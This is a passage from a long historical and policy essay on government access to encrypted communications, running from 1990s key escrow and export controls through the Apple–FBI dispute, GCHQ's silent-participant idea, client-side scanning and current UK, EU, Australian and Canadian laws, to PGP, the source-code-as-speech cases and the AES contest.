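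This removed several objections to Clipper. It could work with a published cipher in ordinary software, and the escrow agent did not have to be part of the government. In some versions, a large company could hold its own keys. Officials came to call these systems "key recovery" and argued that businesses needed them too, because an employee might lose a key or leave without handing it over.

The new designs also had flaws. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung reported attacks on Clipper and several alternatives, including a software escrow system from the company TIS. The British government wanted to make commercial key escrow the norm, but the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson found problems in an official protocol, including difficulty replacing exposed keys.

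Both governments also wanted keys quickly. At the end of 1996, the Commerce Department tied American export licences to key recovery and required recovery agents to answer official requests within two hours at any time of day. A British proposal of March 1997 would have allowed one hour.

### The 1997 risks report and its critics

In May 1997, Abelson, Anderson, Blaze, Diffie and seven other specialists examined these plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They asked what any system, whatever its design, would need to give police fast, secret access to almost all encrypted data, and concluded that the main dangers came from those requirements.

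Critics of escrow began by disputing the claim that businesses wanted the same thing as the police. A company might well want a spare key to its stored files, but it doesn't need one for a telephone call, because the two devices can agree on a new key if the first is lost. A company also has no reason to hide the recovery of a key from its own staff, whereas the police wanted to recover keys without the owner's knowledge. That secrecy removed an important safeguard, because the owner has the strongest reason to notice and report misuse.

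Storing keys also removes a protection called forward secrecy. If two telephones create a new key for each call and then destroy it, nobody can steal that key later to decrypt a recording. With key recovery, a recorded call remains readable for as long as the recovery agent keeps the means to unlock it. The agent's collection of keys is also a much more valuable target than any one customer's keys, and the agent's employees might sell access or give in to blackmail.

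Many of these risks also applied to Clipper, whose designers had tried to limit them with two escrow agents, locked safes and officers who travelled with the disks. Abelson and colleagues replied that splitting keys at least doubled the agents' costs, and that the police would still end up with a complete key, which someone could steal. Time pressure also made careful procedures harder to follow. For each request, a recovery agent would have two hours to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then find the right key and send it securely. Requests might come from any of more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. A criminal who stole a police officer's digital signature key could forge requests for other people's keys.

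The 1997 report argues convincingly that adding key recovery makes a system less secure, because the recovery agent gives attackers another way in. It is less informative about how much less secure, since it does not estimate how often keys would leak and puts the cost at "potentially many billions of dollars" without a detailed calculation. It also cites the failures in Clipper as evidence that even the NSA found such systems hard to design. That is a fair point, but the flaw Blaze found let users stop the police from decrypting their messages and did not expose anyone's messages.

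A year later, in the preface to a second edition, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) wrote that nobody had published a substantive response to their technical concerns. They answered three criticisms without naming the critics.

Some critics wrongly said that the report assumed one huge central store of keys. The report attributed the risks to what governments wanted the system to do, whether one agent held the keys or thousands did. Spreading the keys among many agents makes each agent a less valuable target, but it also gives more people the chance to make a mistake or take a bribe.

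Others pointed out that companies were already developing key recovery products. About 30 had joined an industry group, the Key Recovery Alliance, according to Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*. Abelson and colleagues replied that many of these products served narrow purposes. Businesses mainly wanted to recover their own stored files, which did not require giving outsiders secret access to live communications. They added that the government's export specifications covered whether authorized officials could recover a key, but not the harder problem of keeping everyone else out.

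The last criticism was that the benefits of key recovery outweighed its costs. Abelson and colleagues had studied only the costs and risks, and they left that judgement to policymakers and the market. They therefore could not show that key recovery was a mistake, and a government that valued wiretaps highly enough could accept the risks they described. But it had no tested design from which to judge how large those risks would be. As of mid-1998, Abelson and colleagues knew of no proposal that had gone through the necessary analysis.

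By the end of the decade, the administration had given up on getting key recovery into most products. The Key Recovery Alliance disbanded in 1999. That September, Clinton sent Congress the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act, a bill on police access to decryption keys. Civil liberties groups objected, and the administration backed away from it.

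## The case for official access to phones and private messages

When the Clinton administration gave up on key recovery, the police lost less than they had feared, because most people did not encrypt their calls or files. The companies that stored their email and built their phones could usually read the data, and handed it over when given a warrant. That began to change in September 2014, when Apple announced phones whose encryption depended on the owner's passcode, which Apple did not have. In April 2016, the messaging service WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption by default for its roughly one billion users.

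FBI director James Comey made the case for official access in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2014. He said his agents could get a court order to read a suspect's messages but increasingly lacked the technical means to carry it out. The FBI called this "going dark". A 1994 law required American telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them, but it did not cover most internet messaging services or require carriers to decrypt messages for which they had no key. Comey wanted Congress to close the gap.

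Officials also object to technology companies deciding whether police can access private data. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports a November 2026 statement in which the British government compared private data to a home, a parcel or a car, each of which police can search with a judge's approval. The government said such decisions belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The comparison supports the authority to search, but it works less well for what officials want from the companies, since a judge who approves the search of one house does not make builders keep a spare key to every house.

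In April 2024 European police chiefs, supported by the EU's police agency, Europol, issued a joint declaration asking that police have access to a suspect's data under a warrant and that companies remain able to look for illegal material on their own services. Child-protection bodies care most about the second request, because abused children seldom report the abuse and many investigations begin when a company scans unencrypted messages and finds a known image. A warrant is of little use at that stage because the police don't yet have a suspect. Europol had been more cautious in 2016, when it and the EU's cybersecurity agency warned in a joint statement that built-in access would also give criminals more to attack.

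### Keys Under Doormats

Comey did not say how the access should work. All eleven specialists who had written the 1997 report on key recovery wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) with four others. The paper argued that any requirement to provide access would do more damage than it would have in the 1990s, because far more now depended on encryption.

Part of their argument concerned two techniques that had since become good practice. A duty to keep messages readable would rule out forward secrecy, in which each key is destroyed after use. Authenticated encryption uses the same key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An officer who obtained such a key to read a suspect's messages could therefore also forge new ones, and a defence lawyer could say so in court.

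They also expected the access system itself to contain mistakes, because it would have to work with thousands of products built in different ways, and outside researchers could not easily test a mechanism whose use the police wanted to keep secret. An American company that unlocks messages for the FBI will also get the same demand from China, and it will have to decide whose warrant counts when the sender, the recipient and the server are in three countries.

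The group asked officials to propose a specific design that others could examine. Like the 1997 report, *Keys Under Doormats* did not estimate how often an access system would fail. But it made a central store of keys hard to justify, and none of the three proposals that drew the most attention in the following years included one.

### Unlocking software

In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and then died in a gunfight with the police. Investigators recovered an iPhone 5c that one of the shooters had used for work. It had a four-digit passcode and would erase the keys needed to decrypt its data after ten wrong guesses.

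On 16 February 2016, at the FBI's request, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the phone's operating system. This version had to switch off the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically instead of by hand, and add no delay between them. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work.

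The software would have attacked the passcode rather than the encryption. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible combinations, and the phone's hardware took about 80 milliseconds to check each one, so a computer could have tried them all in a little over 13 minutes. A passcode of six random lowercase letters and digits might have taken five and a half years to guess.

Apple refused. The risk of a leak was fairly small, because an iPhone runs only operating software that Apple has digitally signed. The court allowed Apple to tie the program to this one phone, and altering it to run on another would have invalidated the signature. The Justice Department also offered to let Apple keep the program on its own premises and destroy it afterwards.

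Apple's argument about later cases was stronger. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote that the precedent would let the government force any technology company to undermine its own products. In 2015 and 2016 Apple objected to at least 11 orders under the same act, although most concerned older phones that Apple could already open. Susan Landau, who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, told Congress that signing such software would become routine if the FBI won, and that criminals or foreign agencies could then slip their own requests in among the legitimate ones.

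No higher court settled the matter. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it announced that the FBI had opened the phone with outside help. Comey indicated that this had cost more than $1.3 million. The phone reportedly held nothing about the plot. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had approached some contractors only shortly before going to court, although one of them had nearly finished developing a way to open the phone. While the case was pending, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to apply the 1789 act to a drug suspect's iPhone.

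In April 2016, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to give courts readable data, but they never formally introduced it. Congress did not settle the matter, which is partly why it was left to companies in the United States.

### A silent participant

In November 2018, the website Lawfare published *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, an essay by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They accepted that governments should not have unrestricted access to people's data or expect every request to succeed, but suggested that a messaging company could secretly add the police to a suspect's conversation.

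Suppose Alice writes to a group that includes Bob and Carol. Her phone requests their public keys from the service and encrypts the message so that each of them can open it. The service runs the directory of keys, so it could also return a third key, belonging to the police. Alice's phone would encrypt the message for that key too, and an officer could read it like any other member. The same method would turn a private conversation between two people into a group of three. The app would normally notify users when someone joins, so the company would have to suppress that notice.

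Levy and Robinson compared letting an officer join a chat with attaching crocodile clips to a telephone line, as police once did. This has advantages over Clipper. Nobody has to store users' keys, and the officer sees only messages sent after joining, whereas a Clipper unit key could unlock every recorded call made with that chip.

The proposal, however, depends on the same weakness that Diffie and Hellman warned of in 1976, a false entry in the key directory. In May 2019, 47 companies, organizations and specialists, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, published an open letter opposing the proposal. They pointed out that a messaging company would have to change its app as well as the directory, so that the app could hide a participant. Since everyone uses the same app, every copy would have this ability, and anyone who hacked or coerced the company could use it. Levy and Robinson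 had themselves written that an access system should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users. Levy replied that the idea was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

Companies have since made it harder to add a silent participant to a conversation. In 2023 WhatsApp and Apple both introduced ways for phones to check that the directory is giving everyone the same keys for a given person. A company that wanted to add one would now have to defeat this check too.

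Criminals might also move to another service once they learned of the method. Martin recounts that Levy and Robinson expected the details of any access scheme to come out but did not think criminals would simply switch.

### Scanning before encryption

Neither unlocking software nor a silent participant helps the police find offenders they don't already know about. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to search its customers' devices for known images of child sexual abuse, checking only photos that the customer was about to upload to iCloud.

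The phone would reduce each photo to a short number, called a perceptual hash, which usually stays the same if someone resizes the picture or changes its colours. It would then compare the encrypted number with a list that child-protection organizations had compiled from known images. The phone could not read the result, but it would attach an encrypted voucher to the photo. Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them.

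Apple enforced the threshold with a method called secret sharing. With a threshold of two, for example, the phone could hide the secret number 7 as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each matching photo reveals one point on the line. If the first point is one step across and 10 up, the line could still cross the axis anywhere. A second point, two steps across and 13 up, determines the line, which crosses at 7. Apple's version used a curve that took about 30 points to determine.

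Apple estimated that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year, and employees would look at the flagged photos before reporting anyone. Within two weeks, researchers extracted the hashing program from iPhones and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that the extracted program was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. It paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

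In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (October 2021), fourteen specialists, most of whom had also written *Keys Under Doormats*, examined the whole approach of scanning on users' phones. Their main worry was that a government could order additions to the list of hashes, and users would have no way of detecting them. A phone cannot distinguish the hash of an abuse image from the hash of a banned political cartoon. Apple had promised to use only hashes that organizations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied, which would have made this harder, but a law could override the promise. The specialists also argued that a scanner on every phone searches people whom nobody suspects and gives offenders a copy they can use to practise evading it.

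Supporters of scanning reply that it leaves the encryption intact because the search happens before the message is encrypted. Whether that reply holds depends on what end-to-end encryption is supposed to guarantee. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) describes the guarantee as a rule that nobody except the sender and recipients can learn anything about a message, even whether it contains a particular word. A report that a photo matches a list breaks that rule, although the company learns nothing about photos that do not match.

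A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on what it is looking for. TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes an open letter to EU negotiators that more than 600 scientists signed in December 2026. The scientists wrote that nobody can yet build a detector with an error rate below a few percent for new abuse images or for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. A detector that wrongly flagged 2 percent of innocent messages would produce 20,000 false alarms for every million innocent messages it scanned. The scientists also considered the methods for detecting known images less precise than their makers claimed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, has dismissed objections of this kind as misconceptions about how detection works. One of its officials told TechRadar that the problem was too large to limit detection to individual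 suspects.

### Weighing the risk

Officials answer all these security objections by saying that no system is perfectly secure and that people accept some risk in every other product. In a July 2019 speech, US Attorney General William Barr posed a hypothetical choice between 99 percent protection against cyber threats with police getting 80 percent of the access they sought, and 99.5 percent protection with no police access. He thought society should clearly choose the first. Levy and Robinson argued similarly in a 2022 paper on child safety, which found no reason why on-device scanning could not be done safely in many situations.

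In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed that phone makers guard an unlocking key the way Apple and Google guard their signing keys. The two companies have kept those keys safe, although a thief could use them to install malicious software on a vast number of phones. Under his proposal, a phone would encrypt its passcode with the maker's public key. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the maker, which would decrypt it. The phone would then lock itself permanently so that nobody could alter the evidence. Critics answered that a company uses its signing key rarely and under close control, while requests to unlock phones would arrive every day from many police forces.

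Barr and Ozzie had a good reply to anyone who claims that access must be ruled out whatever its benefits. But Barr invented his percentages for the example, and it is harder to say what the real ones would be. An average can also mislead, because if a thief stole an unlocking key or took over a directory, a very large number of people would lose their protection at once. The specialists showed how access systems could fail but did not measure how likely that was. Governments have since legislated without an agreed estimate.

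### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain has gone furthest in using its powers. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice, a secret order to change its service so that it can comply with warrants. Officials still need a separate warrant to obtain any data.

The government served Apple with such a notice in January 2025. Its exact terms are secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, had the two sides agree on "assumed facts" so it could hold public hearings. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reported that, on those facts, Apple had to maintain the ability to disclose data in iCloud backups and remove encryption "where practicable". The duty covered iCloud users worldwide and allowed targeted warrants,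 including warrants against several people in one investigation, but not bulk collection.

CNA's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* reported that Britain dropped the first notice after months of negotiation with the Trump administration, then issued a second that applied only to customers in the UK. The date of the second notice is unclear. CNA gives July, but Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a case page by one of the groups suing the government, says the *Financial Times* had already reported the notice in October 2025. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge that autumn because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in 2026.

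On 19 November, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's decision in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) ended the government's refusal to confirm that a notice existed. The government had argued that confirmation would harm national security, but the judges found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorized newspaper briefings about the notice, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. At the full hearing, due in the first half of 2027, Apple will argue, among other things, that the government cannot use such notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

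The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep an ability it has long had. Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, from British users. Apple therefore keeps the keys to the backups of many people who are not suspected of a crime. The effect on messages is smaller because, as TechRadar noted, iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted in Britain. Nobody outside the government and Apple knows whether the notice has produced evidence that the police would otherwise have missed.

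### The European Union

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let a court or independent authority order a company to scan its users' messages for abuse images and grooming. According to *Chat Control*, a Mondaq legal summary titled with the critics' name for the proposal, the orders could last up to 24 months for images and 12 for grooming, and could apply to end-to-end encrypted services. In practice, an encrypted service would have had to scan messages on the user's device.

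No company has received such an order, because the law has not passed. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, could not agree on a position. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

A temporary exemption from EU privacy law had allowed voluntary scanning since 2021. In March 2026 Parliament voted 307 to 306 against extending the exemption, and it lapsed in April. In July the EU revived it until April 2028.

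Negotiators were still working on the permanent law in early December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the volunteer-run site anoni.net, reported that they had provisionally left out end-to-end encrypted content. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Parliament wanted to allow scanning only of specific targets and only with a judge's permission, and that the Commission and the Council opposed this. The sides had arranged to meet again on 8 December.

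In June 2025, the Commission also published a roadmap on lawful access to data. In it, the Commission promised a 2026 study of technical options for reading encrypted data, and better decryption tools for Europol from 2030. The roadmap does not compel companies to do anything.

### Australia and Canada

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, officials can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or, with the approval of two ministers, order it to build a new one. They cannot make it introduce a "systemic weakness", which the act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness aimed at one person's device does not count. It is unclear whether adding a silent participant to a conversation would count, since the police would join only that conversation but the company might have to change everyone's app. According to the government's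 annual reports for the first two years, to June 2020, police forces made voluntary requests but issued no compulsory orders. The reports do not cover ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency.

In June 2025, Canada's government proposed similar powers in Bill C-2. The bill would have required communications and internet companies to build the means of carrying out warrants, and let the public safety minister give them secret orders. A company could refuse if compliance would create a "systemic vulnerability", but the cabinet could define that term by regulation. After strong criticism, the government moved the bill's border measures, but not the access powers, into separate legislation that October. It introduced a revised version of the access powers in March 2026, in Bill C-22.

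## The case for leaving strong encryption in everyone's hands

Opponents of export controls, Clipper and the later access laws often campaigned together, but they had different reasons. Some believed people have a right to keep the state out of their conversations. Others wanted to protect companies and infrastructure from thieves and spies. Some thought it was futile to restrict mathematics that anyone could read in a library, and many cryptographers argued that ciphers improve when outsiders publicly try to break them. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. A bank, for example, may want protection from hackers but not mind if a court can get the key.

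### Privacy against the state

The cypherpunks made the bluntest case for privacy as a right. Eric Hughes, Timothy May and John Gilmore founded the group of programmers and activists near San Francisco in 1992. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". People have this power when they buy a magazine with cash, since the shop doesn't need to know their name, but they lose it when they pay electronically or send an email, unless encryption hides the details from the companies in between.

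Hughes thought an open society needed privacy, and he did not expect governments or companies to provide it, so people would have to write the software themselves and give it away. He called encryption "fundamentally a private act" and deplored any regulation of it. Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet also records his confidence that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down".

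May went further in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which he first circulated in 1988. He predicted that governments would cite national security, drug dealers and tax evaders to try to stop the technology, and wrote that many of these concerns "will be valid". He expected people to trade national secrets and stolen material, and said there might even be "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion", but he thought nobody could stop the technology from spreading. In a magazine profile, Elon University's *Crypto Rebels*, he said he saw no chance of change through politics, but that it was already coming through technology.

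May was more candid about criminals than most campaigners, but his prediction is not a reason to welcome what he predicted. Hughes gave a reason that does not depend on how many criminals use encryption, so crime figures cannot refute it. But it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks a judge should be able to override a suspect's privacy.

### Security for business and infrastructure

The security argument had a more conventional sponsor in the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology. Congress had asked the council to review encryption policy, and it appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The members included Martin Hellman, Ray Ozzie and Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA. When the committee reported in May 1996, Dam (1996) warned in *Opening Statement* that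 criminals and corporate spies could access people's financial transactions and medical records, and companies' bids and research.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported that American counterintelligence officials believed technical methods, such as intercepting calls and breaking into computers, accounted for most of the business information US companies lost to foreigners. Faxes made up about half of overseas telecommunications traffic, and foreign governments could intercept them through state-owned telephone companies. The committee estimated that a computer could then scan the intercepted messages at about 10 billion words per dollar.

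Officials usually described the dispute as a contest between privacy and public safety. The committee considered this misleading, because encryption also prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets and serves national security by protecting the power grid and the banking system. Its main finding was that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It also thought that widespread use was inevitable in the long run, and that the government should therefore manage the transition rather than resist it.

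Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances and saw classified evidence. They concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without it. This weakened a common official argument that critics would change their minds if they knew what the government knew.

The committee did not reject official access altogether. It accepted that encryption would impair some investigations and that governments had always claimed the power to open mail and tap telephones when the common good required it. It opposed pushing escrow on the public, since nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the most serious problems the police faced. But it wanted the government to try escrow on its own communications, so that officials would have some experience to build on if encryption later became a significant obstacle for the police.

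It made other suggestions for preserving access:

- Companies on an approved list could import American products stronger than 56 bits if they agreed to provide decrypted data in response to a lawful request.
- Mobile phones could encrypt calls only as far as the ground station. This would stop people from listening in by radio, but police could still tap the call in the telephone network. Fewer customers would then want end-to-end encryption, and criminals would have more trouble finding it.
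- Congress could consider making it a crime to use encrypted communications with the intent to commit a federal crime.
- The government could give high priority to research on new investigative techniques, which the committee expected to help more than escrow.

The committee recommended making products that used 56-bit DES easy to export to most commercial customers abroad, although Blaze and colleagues had called for at least 90 bits earlier that year. The committee had a strong case that businesses needed encryption, but its willingness to settle for DES, which Hughes could not have accepted, shows how much people who make that case can concede to the state.

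### Published mathematics and PGP

Even someone who dislikes widespread encryption may think a ban would be useless. The National Research Council made this argument about a possible American ban on encryption without escrow. Millions of people already used such products, and anyone could download more from websites abroad. A user could encrypt a message with a forbidden program before putting it through an approved device, so it would look legal until the police tried to read it. Prosecutors might struggle even to prove that a file was encrypted, since compressed data can look much the same.

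Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Boulder, Colorado, had already shown how little it took to spread strong encryption. In January 1991 a Senate crime bill included a nonbinding statement that makers of communications equipment should ensure the government could obtain readable messages. Zimmermann feared what might follow, and that June he released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files on a personal computer. A friend helped post it on computer bulletin boards and the internet, and it soon reached other countries.

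PGP combined public-key and shared-key encryption. Its second version, released in 1992, addressed the risk of false directory entries that Diffie and Hellman had warned about. Users could sign one another's public keys, so Alice could trust a key for Bob if someone she trusted had signed it, and no government or company had to run a directory. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped write this version and released it outside the United States, which restricted exports of encryption but not imports.

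In early 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had broken the arms export law. That October, as Russian troops shelled their country's parliament, someone in Latvia wrote to him that PGP had already spread from the Baltic to the Far East and would help democrats if a dictator took power. The cypherpunks' argument is strongest in the circumstances the letter describes, where courts offer little protection from the police, though one letter cannot show how much PGP protected people.

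The export rules generally left printed books alone. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code, the program as programmers write it, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Anyone could mail the book abroad, scan it and rebuild the program. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages to rebuild a later version.

Prosecutors closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or explaining why, so no court decided whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. In about three years, the investigation had not removed PGP from anyone's computer. However, the National Research Council judged that export controls could slow the spread of encryption products, especially hardware, though not the spread of knowledge. PGP spread the knowledge, but it was awkward to use, and most people kept sending unencrypted email.

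### Source code as speech

The treatment of books gave opponents of the rules a legal argument. They argued that if the government could not stop someone from publishing a cipher on paper, it could not stop the same person from publishing it on a disk.

In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department said the book was outside its control. A week later, Karn asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

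Karn sued and lost. Judge Charles Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code. In his view, the government was restricting the disk because it would help foreigners encrypt messages, not because it disapproved of any idea on it. The restriction therefore had to meet only a fairly lenient test, which the Supreme Court had used to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. Richey found it rational to treat the disk differently from the book, because Karn had conceded that typing or scanning the printed code took more time and effort.

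Karn also argued that the restriction was pointless because the same ciphers were available abroad. Richey refused to consider this, saying that courts should not second-guess the president's foreign policy. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court because the Commerce Department had taken over the regulations (*Karn v. U.S. Department of State*).

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the government restricted ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fixed-length value that nobody can feasibly reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle that turned any suitable hash function into a cipher, partly to show that the distinction made no sense. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a paper about it and an explanation in plain English. After he sued in 1995, it dropped the requirement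 for the paper.

A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the ruling by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) compared cryptographers' use of source code to economists' use of graphs. She reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it. The government had argued that the code could still control a computer, but Fletcher said that this function did not remove its protection as speech. Her reasoning about readability fits less easily with an AI model's weights, which nobody reads as text.

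Fletcher objected mainly to the licensing system. Officials had almost unlimited discretion over whom to license, and no deadline applied once they referred an application to the president. Applicants who were refused a license could not go to court. She kept the ruling narrow, stressing that much software expresses nothing and that she was not deciding whether a better-designed control would be lawful.

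Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that Bernstein used code to discuss ideas, but thought most people who downloaded encryption code just wanted to encrypt something. This was a serious objection, since few of PGP's users had any interest in reading its source code. Nelson would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

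Fletcher's ruling lasted less than five months. That September, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, after the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed the export rules, and the appeals court sent the case back without rehearing it.

Bernstein continued to challenge the new rules. McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET that a judge dismissed the case that year after the government promised not to enforce parts of the rules. LWN, a news site about free software, explained that Bernstein had to show both that the rules might be unconstitutional and that the government might use them against him. The case never reached the Supreme Court because the government had already given up most of what he was fighting.

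The ruling that survived came from a case in Ohio brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the restricted code. A district judge upheld the rules, finding the code too functional to count as protected speech.

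In April 2000 the appeals court reversed that decision. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and concluded that the First Amendment protected it. He added that national security could outweigh that protection, but only if the government showed that the harm was real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. Under this test, the wide availability of ciphers abroad, which Richey had refused to consider, could matter a great deal. The court did not apply the test itself, but sent the case back so that the lower court could consider the new export rules.

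Junger later commented in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that his case was the leading authority for the view that computer programs are speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* instead treats Bernstein's 1997 district court victory as the leading authority. Junger had the better claim, since a district court's ruling does not bind other judges. But even the ruling in his case binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and it does not rule out all government restrictions on code.

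### The contest for a new standard

Bernstein's case also depended on the idea that cryptographers need to see one another's code to find the mistakes in it. Zimmermann had learned this from the first version of PGP, for which he designed his own cipher, Bass-O-Matic. Eli Biham pointed out serious flaws in it over lunch at a conference in 1991, and Zimmermann replaced it with IDEA, a published Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key.

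Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a good cipher stays secure after its design is published. The National Research Council made the stronger claim that publication helps produce good ciphers, because outsiders can find flaws and customers can trust the result. The US government tested this when it replaced DES. In January 1997 NIST announced that it would choose an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) through an open contest. It first asked cryptographers to comment on the requirements. Entrants then had to publish their designs, support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and let anyone use the winning cipher royalty-free.

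In August 1998, NIST accepted fifteen entries from teams in twelve countries. The teams also examined one another's ciphers, and as rivals they had good reason to be thorough. Members of other teams found a way to attack Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, at the conference where the company presented it. Researchers found weaknesses in several others over the following year. In August 1999 NIST chose five finalists, including ciphers from IBM and from RSA, a leading American encryption company.

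In October 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST thought all five finalists were secure enough and preferred Rijndael for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. Rijndael had also been the favourite among cryptographers at the last conference, where 86 favoured it and 10 opposed it on their feedback forms. IBM's entry had 13 in favour and 84 against.

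Daemen and Rijmen published their reasons for each part of Rijndael's design, which IBM had not done with DES. They could show, for instance, why differential cryptanalysis would fail. An attacker's best prediction of how a difference between two inputs passes through Rijndael's S-box is right at most one time in 64, compared with one in four for DES. The cipher's layout forces any difference through at least 25 S-boxes in every four rounds, so a predicted path through those rounds holds at most once in 64²⁵, or 2¹⁵⁰, tries. A block has only 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the attacker would run out of messages first, even against four rounds, and the full cipher has at least ten.

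AES has held up well. In 2003 the US government approved it for classified information, including top-secret information if the key had at least 192 bits. In 2011 researchers found an attack on the 128-bit version that was roughly four times faster than trying every key, but the attack is still far too slow to be practical.

The AES contest is weaker evidence that secret design fails, because the NSA's secret work had strengthened DES, and Skipjack also held up well. After Skipjack was published, cryptographers found they could break a version with 31 of its 32 rounds faster than by trying every key, but they found no such attack on the full cipher. The contest gave users a way to check the designers' work, which DES's early critics had lacked. It did not settle who should be allowed to use the cipher, and a key recovery system could have used AES too.

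Public scrutiny also missed a weakness in AES software. NIST had concluded during the contest that looking up values in a table, as Rijndael does with its S-box, would not expose the key to an attacker who timed the computer. In 2005 Bernstein showed that it could, by recovering a complete AES key from a server's response times. The attack worked because a processor fetches recently used parts of a table faster than the rest. The cipher's mathematics was sound, but programmers had to write their software differently, and Intel later added processor instructions that run AES without the tables.

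## Whether export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption

The American export controls were meant only to delay the spread of strong encryption, though opponents often say they failed because it spread around the world anyway. According to the National Research Council, officials expected signals intelligence to become less productive in any case. In the 1990s, people abroad could find strong encryption if they looked for it, so any delay mainly affected those who used whatever browser came with their computer, which usually had only weaker, export-grade encryption.

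### What a determined buyer could find

Researchers at George Washington University tried to list the encryption products made outside the United States. Their report, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), counted 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES, such as IDEA (the cipher in PGP) and triple DES (which applies DES three times). Many others used ordinary DES, so the total overstates how much strong encryption was on sale. More countries were starting to develop encryption products, and products for email and private company networks were growing especially fast.

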